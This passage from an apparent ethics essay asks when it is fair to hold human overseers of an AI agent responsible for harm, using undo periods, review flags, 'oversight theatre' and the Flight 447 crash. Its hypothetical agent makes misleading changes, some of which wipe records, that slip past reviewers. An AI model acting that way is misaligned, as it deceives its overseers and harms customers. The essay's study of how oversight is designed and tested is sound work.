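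Luck is harder to remove. Suppose two overseers at different companies approve the same misleading change after equally careful reviews. At one company the change wipes an unused copy of a database, and at the other it wipes patients' records. The overseers are equally at fault, if at all, but only the second will face an inquiry. More capacity makes such approvals rarer, but who faces an inquiry still depends on luck. Setting rules in advance doesn't remove luck either. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal's luck will then depend on whether her rules happened to anticipate the cases that arose. Air France's neglect of its crews' reports was as serious in 2008 as on the night of the crash. A company can correct for some of this by investigating near misses as thoroughly as disasters and judging the people involved by the same standard.

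A better undo command also doesn't make the job more voluntary. An overseer who took the post because she would otherwise have lost her home did not freely agree to bear its risks. This matters less for her duty to review the flags, since customers rely on her whatever her reasons for being there. Baum and colleagues hold that such duties attach to a role and are not simply a matter of contract. Her lack of free choice matters more if her contract makes her pay for what she misses. The company can't point to her consent if she had no real chance to refuse that clause.

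Finally, added capacity makes it fair to hold an overseer responsible only once it works. When Flight 447 crashed, Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on A330s, but no one had yet replaced the ones on that plane. The server company might announce the 30-minute undo period in March and update the overseer's job description the same day, although the provider will not deliver it until December. For nine months she would have the new responsibility but still only the five-minute period. If she believes the announcement and leaves a flag for ten minutes, the company has made her position worse than if it had promised nothing. Her responsibility should start on the day the command works and lapse whenever it fails.

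### Whether oversight lends legitimacy to bad systems

Ben Green, a researcher who has written about government algorithms, has a more basic objection to oversight rules. He argues that they lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks the output, and keep using an algorithm it should have abandoned.

Added capacity could make this worse. A server company with trained overseers, regular drills and a long undo period looks far more responsible than one with a single tired employee, and outsiders may forget that 95% of the changes still go through unseen. Baum and colleagues' proposal faces a similar objection, since a company could turn written rules and inspection records into "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. They reply only that their requirements make the theatre easier to recognise.

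A better reply starts from their view that some systems should not be used yet. Green's objection is very damaging to a rule that only requires someone to watch the system, but much less so to a rule that forbids using the system until the company has shown that its overseers catch the system's mistakes, because oversight that fails the test then counts against the system. Laux's principle of justification, which calls for such tests, also supports the stricter rule.

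The reply depends on someone having the power to refuse permission, and on evidence that takes a lot of work to gather, as in the case of the inspector with 299 planted changes. The reply also works only for systems whose faults are mistakes. Suppose an agency designs an algorithm to select mainly benefit claimants from poor districts for fraud investigations. A capable overseer could correct every error in the output without changing that policy. In such a case Green's objection stands, and giving the overseer more time or training would not answer it.

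### Trying, explaining, blame and payment

Whether the added capacity makes it fair to hold the overseer responsible depends on which duty she is held to. The *duty to try* requires the least capacity. She had this duty even with the five-minute undo period, for any flag she had some chance of reaching, just as Gilabert's parent ought to draw a card. Under the new measures, she must also use the longer period, take part in the training and report any measure that doesn't work.

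It is fair to give the overseer a *duty to explain* the changes she reviewed and had authority over, whether or not she was at fault. The customer whose records are gone is entitled to hear what she saw and why she let the change through. The managers who set the filter and the agent's pace, not the overseer, owe the customer an explanation of the unflagged changes, and so does the provider if the agent broke its rules.

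*Blame* requires more. On the day in question, she must have been very likely to prevent the harm if she had tried, she must have failed to take reasonable care, and she must have no good excuse. With the capacity in place, the company can fairly blame her for approving a flag unread on a quiet afternoon. It can't fairly blame her for one of the two flags a shift that she reaches too late, or for a well-disguised change that she examined properly. Blaming her also doesn't excuse the company's own faults. In the Uber case, the operator's failure to watch the road does not excuse the company for leaving the car without emergency braking.

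Added capacity has the least effect on *liability to pay*. The company chose to run the agent, keeps the savings and can insure itself against the losses. One late review costs a customer $50,000, which could be most of an overseer's yearly pay. The company should therefore compensate the customer even when the overseer is to blame, and recover the money from her only if she caused the harm on purpose. Baum and colleagues leave this question open, and negligence law may divide the loss differently.

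Paying a fine does not settle who was to blame. Each company's fine over the Flight 447 crash equaled a few minutes of its revenue, Insurance Journal reports. The president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, focused instead on the verdict, which she said had "rehabilitated" the pilots.
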